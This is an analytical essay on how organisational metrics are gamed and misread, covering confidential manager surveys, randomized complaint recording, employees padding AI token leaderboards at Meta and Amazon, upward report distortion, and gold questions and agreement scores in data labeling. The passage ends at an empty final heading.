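In staff surveys the person with less power does the rating, so fear matters more than guilt. David Antonioni tested this in an experiment published in 1994, in which some employees rated their managers anonymously and others had to give their names. Those who gave their names rated their managers higher.

*People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2018) provides good evidence that such surveys can be useful. It uses just over two years of personnel records from a large American technology company, covering thousands of managers and tens of thousands of employees. Each year the company asked staff whether they agreed with six statements about their immediate manager, for example that the manager gave continuous coaching or was somebody they could trust. A manager's score on each statement was the percentage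 of staff who agreed or strongly agreed, and the overall rating was the average of the six scores.

An outside firm ran the survey, and about 95 per cent of staff responded. The employer never saw individual answers. Managers received combined results, and only if enough of their staff had replied, at least three in the first year and five in the second. The survey was confidential but not anonymous. Hoffman and Tadelis (2017) explain in an earlier draft, *How Do Managers Matter?*, that the outside firm could link answers to individual employees to produce statistics. Staff therefore had to trust that firm with their answers.

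The ratings predicted staff turnover, which was 60 per cent lower under managers at the 90th percentile than under those at the 10th. The relationship was also strong for the departures the company most wanted to avoid, including those of its best performers and those it had classed as "regretted".

Unhappy teams might both mark their manager down and leave for reasons unrelated to the manager. To address this, Hoffman and Tadelis looked at employees who joined partway through the period, using scores that other people had given the manager before those employees arrived. They also followed employees who switched managers, and managers who moved to another location or function. All of these comparisons suggested that managers had a real effect on turnover. Better-rated managers did not consistently improve other recorded outcomes, such as their staff's salary growth, promotions or patents.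 The survey therefore seems to have measured whether people liked working for a manager, which is narrower than whether the manager made them more productive.

The scores were also noisy, though less so for larger teams. A manager who scored 10 points higher than another in one year scored only 3.7 points higher in the next. Hoffman and Tadelis blame inattention, passing moods and the crude method of counting agreement. They could correct for much of this noise by using a manager's score from one year to adjust for errors in the other year's. That works well for estimating an average relationship across thousands of managers, but a company that based one manager's bonus on one year's score would be using a much less reliable measure.

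The two drafts differ on whether the company rewarded well-rated managers. In 2017 Hoffman and Tadelis found that these managers received little benefit in pay or promotion. In the version revised in 2020, they found that these managers received higher performance ratings, more promotions and larger pay rises. The later version leaves out lower-skilled staff in customer service and operations, who made up about a third of the earlier data, but this may not fully explain the change. Even if the later findings are right, well-rated managers may have been promoted because their superiors noticed the same things that made their staff stay, rather than because of their scores.

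This limits how far the result applies. It shows that staff will give informative answers when the survey is confidential, which the researchers could verify using resignations, a separate record that managers cannot improve by asking for better scores. If the company had paid managers directly by their survey ratings, employees who liked their manager would have had the same motive for generosity as the employers on the labour market, even with their names kept secret.

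### Recording some complaints at random

Combining survey answers does little to protect staff when they all agree or when the team is small. If a manager learns that all five of his staff distrust him, he knows what each of them answered. If one person in a team of five reports harassment, the manager responsible may be able to guess who reported it, so victims who foresee this will keep quiet.

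Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and their co-authors tried a stronger kind of protection in a telephone survey that asked garment workers in Bangladesh about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey system recorded every complaint and also recorded a random portion of the other answers as complaints.

Randomly turning some answers into complaints gives workers deniability, because a recorded complaint no longer proves that the worker complained. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers report harassment and the system turns 20 per cent of the other 900 answers into complaints. The records then show 280 complaints, of which 180, nearly two thirds, come from workers who reported nothing. A supervisor who obtained the records could not tell whether a worker with a recorded complaint had accused him, and she could truthfully tell him that the system creates complaints at random. Workers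 have to understand this before they answer, or the protection will not make them more willing to speak.

The researchers can still recover the true rate of reporting, because they know how often the system adds a complaint. If t is the share of workers who really complain and f the chance that the system converts any other answer, the recorded share R is

R = t + f(1 − t)

and therefore

t = (R − f)/(1 − f)

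With the figures above, t = (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, which gives back the 10 per cent.

In the experiment, workers with this protection reported more harassment than workers who answered the same questions directly. Chance determined who received the protection, so the two groups should have had similar experiences of harassment. The difference must come from workers who would otherwise have kept silent.

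In the example, the added complaints nearly double the margin of error, and the survey would need about three and a half times as many workers to be as precise as a direct question with equally honest answers. This loss of precision is acceptable in a factory with thousands of workers, since a direct question precisely measures the wrong quantity if victims stay silent. In a team of five, the method reveals very little about the supervisor, because chance alone would produce about one recorded complaint. A company can use it to learn how common harassment is and whether it is confined to a few departments, but would need other evidence before acting against an individual.

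Adding random bad scores also addresses only the fear of being identified. The employers on the labour market already could not be identified when their private scores began to rise. Random bad scores would have given them more protection, but an honest bad score would still have lowered the freelancer's average, which they probably wanted to avoid.

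## Activity counts and status reports that reassure managers

Software logs record how much an employee uses an AI tool, so a lenient rater can't inflate the figure. Employees can still raise it by doing more of whatever the software counts, useful or not.

In 2026 several large technology companies counted their staff's use of AI, and some ranked people by their consumption of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The companies wanted faster or better work, but a token is closer to a cost, since somebody has to pay for the computing. Executives had some reason to treat heavy use as a good sign. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that is accurate, a weaker engineer who spends as much may not produce as much.

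### Token rankings at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a ranking of token use across more than 85,000 staff and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average per employee. The news site The Information revealed the ranking on 6 April 2026, and it was offline two days later. Meta said the employee had chosen to take it down without being asked by the company.

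Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published on 12 May, employees said that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to run needless tasks and raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway.

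On 29 May Amazon shut down KiroRank, which ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon says KiroRank was a trial version used by only some employees. There are three accounts of why it closed, which could all be true. Amazon's internal announcement said that the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking had pushed up costs, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

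Much of what the press reported rests on people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Token statistics do not count in Amazon's evaluations | Amazon |
| Employees built KiroRank without formal approval | Amazon |
| KiroRank raised costs because staff padded their usage | Treadwell, according to people who heard him |
| Colleagues ran needless tasks to raise their totals | Unnamed Amazon employees |
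| "I padded my own usage" (in substance) | Unnamed employees of Amazon and Microsoft |
| Meta did not ask for Claudeonomics to come down | Meta |

Treadwell's remark is the best evidence for padding at Amazon, because a senior executive had little reason to invent the problem. The next best evidence is the admissions by people who padded their own figures. The number of articles is weak evidence because many outlets repeated the Financial Times. None of the reports estimates what share of the tokens went on needless work. The total bill is also uncertain. Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million at the price Munis uses for the top user, while Gergely, in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, puts the figure at $900 million at list prices and perhaps little more than $100 million after discounts.

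### Why people padded a number that paid nothing

People changed what they did even though neither ranking carried a bonus. Some enjoyed the competition. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes an Amazon employee who automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it the most fun they had had at work. Amazon's ranking also awarded badges, and many staff asked for it back after Amazon closed it.

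The same employee had started padding their usage after hearing in a performance review that they used AI too little. This seems inconsistent with Amazon's statement that usage is not a performance measure, though one manager's comment is not company policy. At Meta, the head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company introduced bonuses of 200 per cent or more for its best performers. Rankings without a formal reward were enough to change behaviour, but the staff involved had reason to think the numbers might affect their careers.

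An employer's assurance does little about this while managers can see the figures. When the Financial Times wrote about Amazon, the company had recently restricted each employee's usage statistics so that only the employee and their managers could view them. This would have reduced competition between colleagues but not employees' fear of their managers. The technology company whose staff surveys predicted resignations went further and never received individual answers.

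Fear leads people to game metrics differently than rivalry does. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, interviewed a Microsoft engineer who didn't want to top the company's ranking, only to avoid looking like a light user. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features to throw away, and used it for jobs that would have been faster by hand. An engineer at Salesforce described one tool that showed each person's spending beside an expected minimum and another that showed colleagues' spending. Many developers looked up their colleagues' figures and aimed slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average rises every month, and so does the spending needed to look normal.

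### Where a usage count helped

Companies had a reasonable case for counting something. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg (2026) interviewed in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, thinks that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive. A count can show whether they have tried it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* separates the adoption of AI from the intensity of its use, and treats only intensity as easy to game. Adoption can be gamed too, since a developer who asks one pointless question a week counts towards Amazon's 80 per cent. But each person can add only one to that count, which limits the padding, while a token total has no upper limit.

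Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, started a token ranking in 2025, before the others, and Gergely considers it a success. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, publicly celebrated heavy users but also looked into what the top spenders were doing. The company later renamed the ranking a usage dashboard to discourage people from competing. It also added an automatic cut-off for anyone whose spending jumps within a day, which an employee can lift if the spending was deliberate. The cut-off caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar found each person's cost per token more informative than their total spending, because the expensive tokens tended to come from people doing difficult work.

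This account comes mainly from the executive in charge and includes no figures on output, but the reasoning is plausible. People who expect a senior colleague to ask about a large bill have a reason to avoid wasteful spending. Thawar could talk to the top spenders because there were only a few of them. These conversations would not catch the Microsoft engineer, who aimed for the middle to avoid standing out.

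Amazon replaced raw totals with a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Someone now has to judge what counts as useful, which brings back the leniency that software logs avoid.

### Much more code, slightly more software

If staff pad their activity, activity will rise faster than output, but a gap between the two does not prove padding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a very large gap that has an ordinary explanation.

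Researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, by combining its public records with Microsoft's internal data on the use of AI tools. They matched each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. They used the earlier year to avoid comparisons with people who were already using AI privately.

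The number of commits (saved batches of related changes) rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete code as a developer types, by 140 per cent once developers added agents that edit files under supervision, and by 180 per cent with agents that work unattended. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by 30 per cent.

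The contrast between 180 and 30 is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for unattended agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. When the same tools are compared on both measures, commits rose by 140 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The gap is widest at the start of the process, where supervised agents alone raised lines of code by 741 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for releases.

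Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still handle, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Suppose the amount of code reaching one of these stages rises by a factor A while the people there work as before. In their model the output of that stage rises by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the weight of incoming code in the stage's output, and σ (sigma) is how easily extra code makes up for missing human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra code hardly makes up for missing effort and that ρ equals −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21 per cent. A tenfold increase raises it by 26 per cent, which is also the limit however much code arrives. If the 21 per cent gain passes through another stage of the same kind, it shrinks to about 9 per cent.

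This calculation assumes that nobody is padding their activity. If a company's commits doubled while its releases rose by a tenth, it could not tell from those two figures whether its engineers were gaming a target or waiting for reviewers. It would have to look at what the extra activity consisted of or when it happened. Padding should start when a ranking appears and drop off when the ranking ends, with little change in output either time. Amazon and Meta could both check this because each closed its ranking on a known date.

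The study has limits that affect the comparison. It was not an experiment, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, although the researchers matched on the previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on tools without AI. It mostly misses software that companies write for their own use, which is a good part of the work of engineers at Amazon and Meta. It also has little direct information on quality.

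Release counts are a proxy too. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025 across four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

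### Requirements that nobody has time to meet

Managers also rely on reports that people write about their own units, and these can be inaccurate even without any ranking or bonus. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College monograph, examined how officers report on mandatory training. It starts from a 2002 War College study, which found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training of a company commander, with only 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could complete every mandatory task.

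A commander in this position must either admit that some training did not happen or report something false. Wong and Gerras argue that admitting it was rarely an option, because the Army tolerated so few failures. They spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, who confirmed that they could not meet the requirements. They conclude that units chose which tasks to do properly and which to simply report as done, and that repeated exposure to these demands had left many officers "ethically numb" about signing for work that had not been done.

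The discussions were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often officers signed false reports. The arithmetic is harder to dispute. Unless units could meet two requirements with the same day's training, even a company that did nothing else would miss at least 41 of the 297 required days. If every such company reports full compliance, some of the reports must be false, and headquarters could have worked this out without interviews.

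The same test applies to people who check AI output. At two minutes each, 300 answers take ten hours to read. If a reviewer's log has 300 approvals for every eight-hour day, she is either reading faster than the work allows or approving some answers unread.

Unlike people who pad their token counts, the Army officers won no prize for their false reports, but they avoided the trouble of reporting a shortfall. When only one answer is acceptable, every unit gives it, and nobody can tell from the reports which companies are well trained. Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements, and suggest that leaders might aim for full compliance everywhere but be satisfied when a unit reports 85 per cent in some areas. A commander could then tell the truth without ruining a career. If 85 per cent became a fixed target, however, units could start reporting it whatever they had done. Wong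 and Gerras also allow that the habit of false reporting may be as old as large bureaucracies.

### How small adjustments add up

Most misleading reports are probably milder than a false signature. A manager may leave out a problem that she expects to fix by Friday, or describe a delay as a risk of delay. Such changes matter more when a report passes through several people on its way up.

Suppose a contractor is labeling a dataset, and 60 per cent of the labels are ready while 40 per cent need more work. Four people report on this in turn, each seeing only the previous report. Each leaves out a quarter of the remaining problems, assuming they will resolve on their own.

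| Reporter | Share of labels reported as ready |
|---|---|
| (True state) | 60% |
| Team leader | 70% |
| Site manager | 78% |
| Account manager | 83% |
| Client's data manager | 87% |

In general, if the true shortfall is g and each of n people trims it by a fraction c, the shortfall that reaches the top is

g(1 − c)ⁿ

Nobody in the example changed the figure by more than ten points, and the later reporters changed it least, but the executive at the top still reads that 13 per cent of the work remains when the true figure is 40. Averaging reports from more teams would not help, because the errors are shared, like those of labelers who prefer long answers.

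Warnings also get lost. If each of the four people passes on a serious warning 80 per cent of the time, only 41 per cent of warnings reach the executive. If three projects in ten are in serious trouble, then so are two in ten of the projects the executive receives no warning about. The lack of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that a project is going well.

Real organisations don't always follow this pattern. Some managers understate progress to leave themselves room for a bad month, and a suspicious manager may correct an optimistic report. An executive who knows that reports run optimistic could mark them all down, but that penalises teams that reported accurately and gives them a reason to exaggerate next time.

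A figure can mislead senior managers even if nobody alters it, because its context is lost as it is reported upward. Tom's Hardware points out that the data large technology companies use to plan data centres and order chips includes both paying customers' tokens and those used by Amazon's and Meta's own developers. The article does not claim that the demand is invented, but a planner who sees only the total cannot tell how many tokens came from people trying to look busy without asking the engineers or sampling their prompts.

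## Scoring labelers with test questions and agreement

Unlike a token total, a labeler's score depends on the answers she gives. It usually comes from gold questions, from agreement, or from both.

### How gold questions work

Someone has to settle the answers to gold questions before using them to score labelers. Appen, which runs a labeling platform, calls these "test questions", and its *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job. They should look exactly like ordinary tasks, and a labeler who follows the instructions should be able to get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that the answers must be certain. If careful people would split evenly on a question, nobody can tell a thoughtful wrong answer from a guess.

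New labelers usually start with a quiz of only gold questions. Once they pass, the company mixes more gold questions into their ordinary work. Appen's default is one on each page of tasks. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that at least 5 per cent of tasks be gold questions and that companies keep replacing them. The share varies a lot between projects, and in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) at least a fifth of each labeler's judgments were tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of tests should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so the tests equal 10 per cent of the total for 100 labels but 2 per cent for 2,500.

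The company then sets a pass mark, often about 70 per cent. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset for detecting propaganda and emotion, the researchers gave 15 candidates an exam of 100 gold texts, required a score above 70 per cent on both tasks, and kept the three highest scorers.

According to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a labeler who fails the quiz gets no pay and can never work on that job. If she passes but later falls below the mark, the platform stops trusting all her answers and collects them again from other people. A gold question therefore matters much more to her than an ordinary one, although she earns nothing extra for it. Some of the answers collected again were right the first time, and, as Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, redoing them takes extra time and money.

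A short test also misclassifies many labelers. The table gives the chance that a labeler gets at least 70 per cent of the gold questions right.

| Labeler's true accuracy | Passes on 10 questions | Passes on 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 97% |
| 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 50% (guessing yes or no) | 17% | 0.3% |

A ten-question test rejects about one good labeler in eight and admits more than a third of the mediocre ones. A 50-question test is much more accurate, but the company has to pay for 50 answers it already has. A platform that removes people as soon as they drop below the mark removes more good labelers than the table shows, because a good labeler can have an unlucky run early on.

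The company can also get its gold answers wrong. Appen lets labelers contest a test question, and it automatically pauses a job if too many labelers miss or contest the questions. According to Appen's guide to test questions, when the company corrects or withdraws a question, the platform raises the scores of labelers who missed it and lets those it had removed resume work.

Labelers who miss a test question normally see the correct answer and the reason for it. This teaches them the rules but also reveals which question was the test. Appen therefore offers a setting that hides the answer, which makes it harder for labelers to share test questions but prevents them from learning from their mistakes.

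The mix of answers in the gold set also matters. If one in five of the tax assistant's answers is faulty and the gold set has the same mix, a labeler who marks everything as sound without reading it scores 80 per cent and passes. If half the answers in the gold set are faulty, he scores 50 per cent and fails. Appen recommends a balanced set for questions of this kind, while *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends that gold questions follow the same distribution as the other tasks.

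Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict. If one task in ten is a test and half the tests contain a faulty answer, a labeler who notices a faulty answer has a 22 per cent chance of looking at a test, compared with 6 per cent for a sound answer. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* used another method to catch labelers who never read the tasks, discarding the work of anyone who answered yes unusually often.

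### When labelers pool what they have seen

Gold questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse a small set. In *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018), Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed that this reuse lets a group of labelers work out which questions are tests. They extended the study in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), adding an experiment with real labelers.

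They consider a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions, using the default settings of Figure Eight, a labeling platform. Each labeler takes a ten-question quiz and then works through pages of nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. Three people answer each ordinary task. If every labeler completes nine pages, the job needs about 74 people, and each sees 19 gold questions. Each gold question then comes up about 14 times, compared with three times for an ordinary task.

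No single labeler can notice this, because the platform never shows anyone the same gold question twice. A group can if its members pool counts of the questions they have seen, even without sharing answers. In the researchers' simple model, the group can recognise a gold question with more than 99.9 per cent probability once 50 people have taken part, even if each completes only one page.

Checco and colleagues estimated the effect on real jobs by replaying the logs of two in which people had sorted sentences from political texts by policy area. They assumed that every labeler used the shared counts, answered only the questions that looked like tests, and guessed on any test the method missed. The first job had 336 labelers and 29,594 answers. Its gold set was unusually large, at 12.4 per cent of all questions, so they repeated the exercise with the set cut to 4.4 per cent.

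The average score on the gold questions stayed above the 70 per cent pass mark in every version. When the gold set was small or few people answered each ordinary task, the simulated labelers finished in about a fifth of the original time, after an early period when the counts were too low to be useful. They read about two of the ten questions on a page. In the second job, with 230 labelers and 76,183 answers, accuracy fell by 4 per cent and the time taken fell by about half. The company's quality report would have looked almost normal, although the labelers had skipped much of the ordinary work.

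These results come from a simulation in which all labelers cooperate and shirk. Checco and colleagues estimate that participants would save negligible time if only a tenth of labelers took part.

The 2020 experiment tested how labelers behave when they know which questions are gold questions. The 244 labelers, from 46 countries, read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. One group worked normally, another saw a marker on every gold question, and a third saw unreliable markers.

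Labelers with accurate markers spent longer on the marked questions and less time on the others, but about the same time overall. Their accuracy averaged 87.3 per cent per page, against 79.4 per cent for the group without markers. They seem to have used the first three pages to check whether the markers worked. After that, they got 92 per cent of the ordinary questions right, while the group without markers got 64 per cent. The group with unreliable markers did no better or worse than the group without any.

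The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests were relieved labelers of some stress. That is possible, but the 28-point gap looks suspiciously large. Labelers in a pilot run got about 90 per cent of the ordinary questions right, so the comparison group may have been weak. The participants also knew that the people running the job had supplied the markers. The experiment is good evidence that labelers don't always neglect ordinary questions when they can identify the tests. It does not show what they would do in a long, badly paid job with a tool they had built themselves.

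Checco and colleagues considered several defences, and most of them cost money or catch the wrong people.

| Defence | What they found or expected |
|---|---|
| Write more gold questions | Works, but going from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent would add about 54 per cent to the cost of the job |
| Have more people answer each ordinary task | Limited benefit, and it costs more |
| Keep the same labelers for longer | Fewer quizzes, so each gold question comes up less often |
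| Always show the least-used gold question next | No significant difference in the simulation |
| Generate new gold questions by software | Ideal if they differ enough, but costly to design |
| Look for people who rush ordinary tasks | Penalises honest people who work fast or take extra care when they recognise a test |

Keeping labelers for longer seems the best value, partly because people improve with practice, but it requires more test questions because each labeler can see a question only once. In Appen's example, a job has 15 test questions and ten tasks per page. The quiz uses ten of the test questions, and the remaining five are enough for five pages, or 45 ordinary answers. Appen's newer system has a setting that lets labelers continue unchecked after the test questions run out.

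Checco and colleagues describe gold questions as surveillance that gives the company all the power, so they do not treat the attack as simple cheating. They hope the threat of collusion will push companies towards quality control based on trust. Labelers also have an ordinary motive to spot the test questions, because they can lose the job over a careless answer to one and would like to know where to concentrate.

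### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement scores don't require known correct answers. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of tasks on which two labelers give the same label. It makes labelers look more consistent than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each flag 5 out of 100 answers as faulty, and only one answer is flagged by both. Their raw agreement is 92 per cent, even though they disagree on eight of the nine answers that either of them flagged.

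Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for this. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeler flagged the same number of answers but chose them at random. In the example, two random labelers would both flag an answer with probability 0.05² and both pass it with probability 0.95², so pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

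Now suppose the tax assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are faulty. Two careful labelers read them separately. Each flags 75 per cent of the faulty answers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the sound ones, which makes 23 flags each. Assume that their slips are independent. On a faulty answer they agree if both catch the fault or both miss it, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time. On a sound answer they agree 0.10² + 0.90² = 82 per cent of the time. Overall

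pₒ = 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.781

pₑ = 0.23² + 0.77² = 0.646

κ = (0.781 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646) = 0.38

Two other labelers take a shortcut and flag every answer without bullet points. This flags 23 of the 100 answers, but bullet points have nothing to do with whether the tax advice is right.

| | Careful pair | Shortcut pair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each labeler flags | 23 | 23 |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 100% |
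| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 1 |
| Share of faults each labeler catches | 75% | 23% |
| Share of each labeler's flags that are correct | 65% | 20% |

A manager who looks only at agreement would keep the shortcut pair and retrain the careful one.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, explain this kind of failure with two terms from the social sciences. Reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity means that the result is correct. Agreement between labelers is evidence of reliability, but Harvey and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of validity, because labelers can misunderstand the task in the same way.

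The two are still connected, because two labelers who disagree on a task with a single right answer cannot both be right. The careful pair disagree on about 22 answers, and a manager who checks those will find at least one mistake in each case. Low agreement on a factual task therefore proves that some labels are wrong, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are right.

### What majority voting adds

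A majority vote improves the labels if labelers make different mistakes. Three labelers as careful as the first pair would together catch 84 per cent of the faults and wrongly flag about 3 per cent of the sound answers. Five would catch 90 per cent and wrongly flag less than 1 per cent. Three or five labelers using the bullet-point shortcut would still catch 23 per cent.

So the labelers with the lower kappa produce the better dataset once the company combines their votes. Jin and colleagues note that a majority vote assumes that people answer independently and equally well, and that it performs poorly with only a few answers per question. Statistical methods can give more weight to labelers who seem more accurate. Methods that judge accuracy by how often a labeler matches the others give the most weight to people who share a mistake.

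Voting can also make an honest labeler look like the problem. If one careful labeler is grouped with two people who use the shortcut, the shortcut wins every vote. The careful labeler matches the majority on about 65 per cent of the answers, with a kappa of zero, so by this measure she is no better than somebody flagging answers at random. A company that drops labelers for low agreement will drop her. If she notices, she can raise her agreement by using the shortcut too.

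Gold questions would catch this shortcut if half the answers in the set were faulty, because a careful labeler would score 82.5 per cent on average and someone using the shortcut would score 50. If the set had the same mix as the ordinary work, the shortcut would score about 66 per cent, close enough to a 70 per cent pass mark that someone using it could pass a short test by luck. Gold questions also have to represent the work. Two people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that unrepresentative gold labels will keep missing the same problems.

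### Why teams go on chasing agreement

*Data Annotation as Measurement* draws on 132 publications and on interviews with ten researchers who had labeled data, nine of whom had also managed labeling projects. Most of the managers calculated agreement and tried to get it high because other people, such as the reviewers of academic papers, expected it. Several acknowledged that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct. There is also no settled threshold for a good score, and an earlier review that Harvey and colleagues cite found 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent.

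One interviewee was labeling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so labelers disagreed about whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team switched to labeling longer passages, which raised agreement. But the new rule counted three references in a passage as one, and the interviewee knew that repetition matters, since a listener will probably give more weight to a claim heard five times. The team had raised the score by measuring something slightly different, a trade-off the interviewee openly acknowledged.

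Harvey and colleagues sort labeling problems by source, because different problems need different remedies. *Error* means the labeler did not follow the instructions, so training or feedback may help. *Ambiguity* means the instructions leave the answer open and need rewriting. *Impossibility* means the data lack the necessary information, as when a photograph is too blurry to identify a bird. *Subjectivity* means the answer depends on the labeler's values or beliefs. *Identity* means the wrong kind of labeler did the work, as when an AI system answers a question about human preferences.

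Each of these can lower agreement, but managers often assume the labelers made errors. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers responded to widespread disagreement, a sign that the task was unclear, by rejecting large numbers of labelers and refusing to pay them. This is unfair to the labelers and does not fix the instructions.

They suggest cheap ways of finding the source of a disagreement. A company can add a button for "this cannot be labeled", which separates missing information from unclear instructions. It can also ask the same person to label the same item again some weeks later. Someone who gives a different answer was probably guessing or tired, while someone who disagrees with her colleagues but repeats her own answer more likely holds a different view. Of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research, only 56 reported doing this. Repeat labeling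 would not expose the bullet-point shortcut, because a person who applies a simple rule will give the same answer every time.

Low agreement can be useful when a team treats it as a sign of a problem with the task. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot study in astronomy in which people and language models judged, among other things, whether research questions had been "substantially resolved". The human labelers, a non-expert and a professional labeling team, gave the same answer only 41 to 44 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. The researchers attributed this partly to their instructions, which did not specify how sceptical a reader should be, and not to a lack of diligence. They plan to use fewer categories with conditions that people can check, and to require a minimum kappa between people before they score any model against the labels.

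In the same study, every pair of models agreed with each other more closely than any model did with a person. Agreement alone cannot show whether the models applied the instructions more consistently or share habits of judgement, as the shortcut pair do.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Whether a joke is offensive depends partly on who hears it. Suppose three labelers in ten find a certain kind of joke offensive, such jokes make up 40 per cent of the tasks, and the three agree with the majority on everything else. They then match the majority on 60 per cent of tasks, so a company with a 70 per cent threshold will remove them. The remaining seven agree perfectly, and the dataset now records that nobody minds these jokes. The three had made no errors, and by removing them the company has lost the information that 30 per cent of its labelers objected.

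Gold questions can do the same damage if the company accepts only one answer. Appen recommends accepting several answers when a task is partly subjective, so that a labeler can call a post either slightly or highly positive. It also advises customers not to run surveys on its platform, since test questions can't check opinions. Jin and colleagues point out that even subjective tasks usually have some wrong answers. People may disagree about whether a person in a photograph is dressed fashionably, but they should agree that a photograph with nobody in it doesn't show a fashionably dressed person. A company can use questions of that kind to test attention without scoring labelers on matters of taste.

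If disagreement is real, the company needs enough people to measure it. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research study of how to spend a fixed labeling budget when comparing two models. The peer-reviewed version is *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues. The researchers built a simulator from real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations reliably detected a difference between the models.

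Researchers usually collect between one and five ratings per item. Korn and Welty found that this was often too few and that reliable results often needed more than ten. If the aim is to measure how often a model matches the majority answer, adding items helps more than adding raters, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, for example 100 items with ten ratings each.

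Other studies differ on how many ratings each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another when it tracked individual raters' habits across items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the opposite, that rating more documents once gives more stable results than rating half as many twice.

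The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the last study compared one rating with two and tested whether the ranking of systems stayed stable, which is close to the case where Korn and Welty also recommend more items. But all of these studies measure reliability, meaning whether somebody repeating the exercise would get the same result. Adding raters does not remove an error that the raters share.

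### What the scores are good for

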